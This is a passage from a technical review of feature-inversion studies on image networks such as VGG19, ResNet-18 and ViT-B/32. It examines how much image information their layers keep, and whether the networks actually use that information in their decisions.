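| conv4_1 | 2.7 | 0.40 ± 0.30 | 0.51 |
| conv5_1 | 0.7 | 0.11 ± 0.17 | – |

The estimate assumes that a layer has $\rho$ features per pixel value and stretches all changes to the image equally. Most of the noise then points in directions that no image can produce, and a least-squares fit ignores it. Only a fraction $1/\rho$ of the noise variance remains, so the layer tolerates $\rho$ times as much relative noise as the pixels do. A size of 0.32 for pixels corresponds to a noise variance 1.16 times that of the image, which gives an expected size of $1 - 1/\sqrt{1 + 1.16\rho}$ for the layer.

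This crude estimate is almost exactly right for conv1_1 and somewhat low for the next two entries, so redundancy explains most of the tolerance in the early layers. Onoo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by simulating 100 artificial neurons that encode a single number. The number can still be recovered after noise moves the neurons' responses well away from their original values.

At conv4_1, the measured size falls below the estimate and varies widely between photographs. The estimate doesn't apply to conv5_1, which has fewer features than the image has pixel values. The standard deviation at conv5_1 exceeds the average, so the size was probably zero for many photographs.

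Noise at a distance of 0.7 moves the feature vector more than twice as far as replacing it with an unrelated photograph's features would. This assumes that the two photographs' features are uncorrelated and have the same mean and variance, in which case they differ by about 1.4 standard deviations per entry. Inversion still returns the original picture after the noise is added, but would be expected to return the other photograph after the replacement, so the direction of a change matters more than its size. The experiment tested only random directions, so a large representation size doesn't protect a photograph's features against a deliberate change.

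Onoo and colleagues don't say whether they took the VGG19 features before or after the ReLU, and they don't mention clipping the targets. Leaving the targets unclipped would be reasonable in either case, because values before the ReLU can be negative, and clipping values after it would bias the noise, as in the earlier example of 100 noisy features.

### When the search sets the limit

The same study tested four images of random pixels, and their representation size was zero at every layer. VGG19 is unlikely to be the cause, at least at the first layer, which computes 64 numbers from the 27 pixel values in each 3-by-3 patch and so has more than enough outputs to preserve them. The cause may instead be the generator, Deep Image Prior, which tends not to produce noise. A pixel search on the same four images would help show whether the network or the generator was responsible.

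Onoo and colleagues also compared eight photographs that VGG19 classified correctly with eight that it badly misclassified. The correctly classified photographs had larger representation sizes, mainly in the deeper layers. The researchers suggest that representation size could help diagnose individual predictions. But with only eight photographs in each group, the difference might have arisen because the misclassified ones were more cluttered and harder to reconstruct.

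Inverting CLIP's features with Deep Image Prior was unstable and often produced a single flat colour, whichever layer the features came from. Information rarely disappears in an early layer and reappears in a later one, so if an early layer sometimes inverts well, a flat image from that layer suggests that the search failed. A low average size for CLIP would therefore be weak evidence that it discards more information than VGG19 does.

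The researchers repeated the VGG19 experiment without Deep Image Prior, directly optimising pixels from a random start, and report that the main finding held. Together with the control on raw pixels, this makes it hard to attribute the early layers' tolerance to the generator.

### A close feature match with the wrong image

Onoo and colleagues recover a photograph well from noisy features at a distance of 0.7, even though the photograph's own features have a correlation of only 0.3 with that noisy target. Shu's ordinary search on ResNet-18 produced an image whose features matched the target closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.9575, but whose pixels had a similarity of only 0.0351.

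| | Onoo and colleagues, early VGG19 layers | Shu, end of ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Features per pixel value | 5 to 21 | 0.17 |
| Starting point | Random | Random |
| Image prior | Deep Image Prior, or none | Smoothness penalty, penalty on large values, random shifts |
| Steps | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Target | Noisy features | Exact features |

The starting point can't explain the difference in results, since both searches began at random. It does affect which wrong image the ResNet-18 search finds, since different restarts produced different images. The number of steps probably matters little, since Shu tried between 1,000 and 3,000 and found that more steps barely improved the image.

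The ResNet-18 search used a weak prior, while Onoo and colleagues succeeded on the early layers of VGG19 without one, so the lack of a prior isn't enough to explain the difference in results. A stronger prior might still have helped at the end of ResNet-18.

The most obvious difference is the layer. Shu inverted the sum at the end of the last block. This sum has 25,088 values, one for every six pixel values, and comes before the block's ReLU, so negative targets are not an obstacle. Even on VGG19, the method that worked well on early layers mostly failed at conv5_1, which has four times as many features per pixel value.

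Zhang and colleagues' diffusion experiments, described earlier, suggest that depth and the prior both matter. At layer 12 of ResNet-18, their diffusion search recovered a close likeness where the plain pixel search had failed. This may not hold at the very end of the network, since the diffusion search also failed near the end of ResNet-50. Settling the question for ResNet-18 would require running both searches on both layers, with and without the noise.

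The pixel cosine of 0.035 may also understate how good the reconstruction looks, because a picture with the right object in the wrong place can score close to zero. The search randomly shifted the image by up to four pixels during optimisation, which makes exact alignment even less likely.

### Using the original image's derivatives

Shu argues that an ordinary search leaves out how the network processed the particular photograph. Shu's alternative works backwards from the features, estimating the activations at earlier and earlier points in the network until it reaches the pixels.

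Let $h$ be the activations at a later point, with $C$ channels, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives from the earlier point to the later one, computed at the original photograph. For a simple chain of layers, the estimate of the earlier activations is

$$y_0 = G J^\top \frac{h}{C}, \qquad y = y_0 + D J^\top (h - J y_0).$$

1. Backpropagation carries $h$ back through $J^\top$. This produces a gradient, and a gradient has the wrong scale to serve as an estimate. If a layer multiplies one value by 10 and another by 0.1, it turns (1, 1) into (10, 0.1), and backpropagation multiplies by the same factors again, giving (100, 0.01).
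2. The matrix $G$ corrects this. In the example, it would multiply the first value by 0.01 and the second by 100.
3. The method passes the first estimate $y_0$ forwards through $J$ and compares the result with $h$. It then carries the difference back, and a second matrix, $D$, turns it into a correction.

Shu fitted $G$ and $D$ by linear regression on 4,096 other photographs, with separate matrices for different spatial frequencies. Each inversion then took 0.14 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for the ordinary search. Over 1,024 photographs, the pixel cosine averaged 0.931 for ResNet-50, 0.702 for a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), and 0.504 for Swin-T, a transformer that attends to small windows of the image. The second correction helped the transformers most, raising the average for ViT-B/32 from 0.312 to 0.702.

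High scores here do not show that the final features contain the photograph. Shu tested this by combining the features of photograph A with the derivatives from photograph B. On ResNet-18, the output closely matched B, the source of the derivatives, with a cosine similarity of 0.939. Its similarity to A was only 0.034.

Derivatives can reveal details of a photograph that the final features have lost, because the derivatives depend on which ReLUs are on at every layer, including early layers with fine spatial detail. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already found that a decoder could produce nearly the same reconstruction from the on-off pattern of a single layer as from the full features.

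Shu argues that the method isn't copying the original, because features of zero give an output of zero. That only rules out adding the same picture to every output. A method that multiplied photograph B by the average of the target features would also return zero for a target of zero, but it would return a picture of B for almost any other target.

The target has some effect on the output. When Shu kept one photograph's derivatives and inverted single channels separately, the outputs had an average cosine similarity to one another of 0.497 on ResNet-18 and 0.230 on ViT-B/32. A simple copying method would have given 1, apart from changes of sign. Shu therefore treats the output as a picture of what a chosen feature responds to in a known photograph, and says that similarity to the photograph is not the measure of success. The method can't recover an unknown image.

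### Testing whether the network uses the features

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change its features and see whether its output changes. Shu did this alongside the inversions, and one result clearly shows the difference between information the features contain and information the network uses.

ViT-B/32 divides a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. Shu inverted the features of one patch at a time on 128 photographs and measured how much of the output's total magnitude fell within that patch. More of the photograph appeared in the inversion when the features came from deeper layers. The patch's share was 41.7% at layer 2, 13.9% at layer 8 and 6.5% at layer 14, compared with 2% for an even spread.

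Shu then set each patch's features to zero and measured the change in the gap between the two highest class scores. At layer 14, the gap didn't change for any patch, because the classifier reads only the class token and no later layer passes information from the patches to it. Features at this depth can therefore produce a detailed picture without influencing the decision.

The same caution applies to some decoder results. OpenAI's CLIP also uses only the class token to compare a picture with a caption, so the pictures that Allakhverdov and colleagues decoded from its final patch features show information that isn't used in that comparison. A vision-language model that receives the patch features could still use that information.

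At layer 8 of ViT-B/32, the patches can still affect the class token. Shu ranked the patches at this layer by multiplying their features by the gradient of the score gap. Removing the highest-ranked patch reduced the gap by 0.373 more than removing a random one (95% interval 0.217 to 0.544).

Shu also tested groups of channels in three networks trained to identify bird species. For 16 correctly classified photographs per network, Shu used a similar ranking to choose groups of 1, 4, 8 or 16 channels at four depths, then replaced their values with averages. This reduced the score gap more than replacing random groups did in all 48 combinations of network, depth and group size. The ranking already predicts which channels support the decision, so this result mainly confirms the ranking. The inverted images of those channels played no part in choosing them, and seeing a beak in one doesn't show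 that the beak caused the decision.

These studies did not include the equivalent test for colour, but the red-blue swap found by Allakhverdov and colleagues would make one possible. An experimenter could apply the swap to SigLIP2's patch features before the encoder combines them into a single vector, then check whether a photograph of a red car now matches the caption "a blue car".
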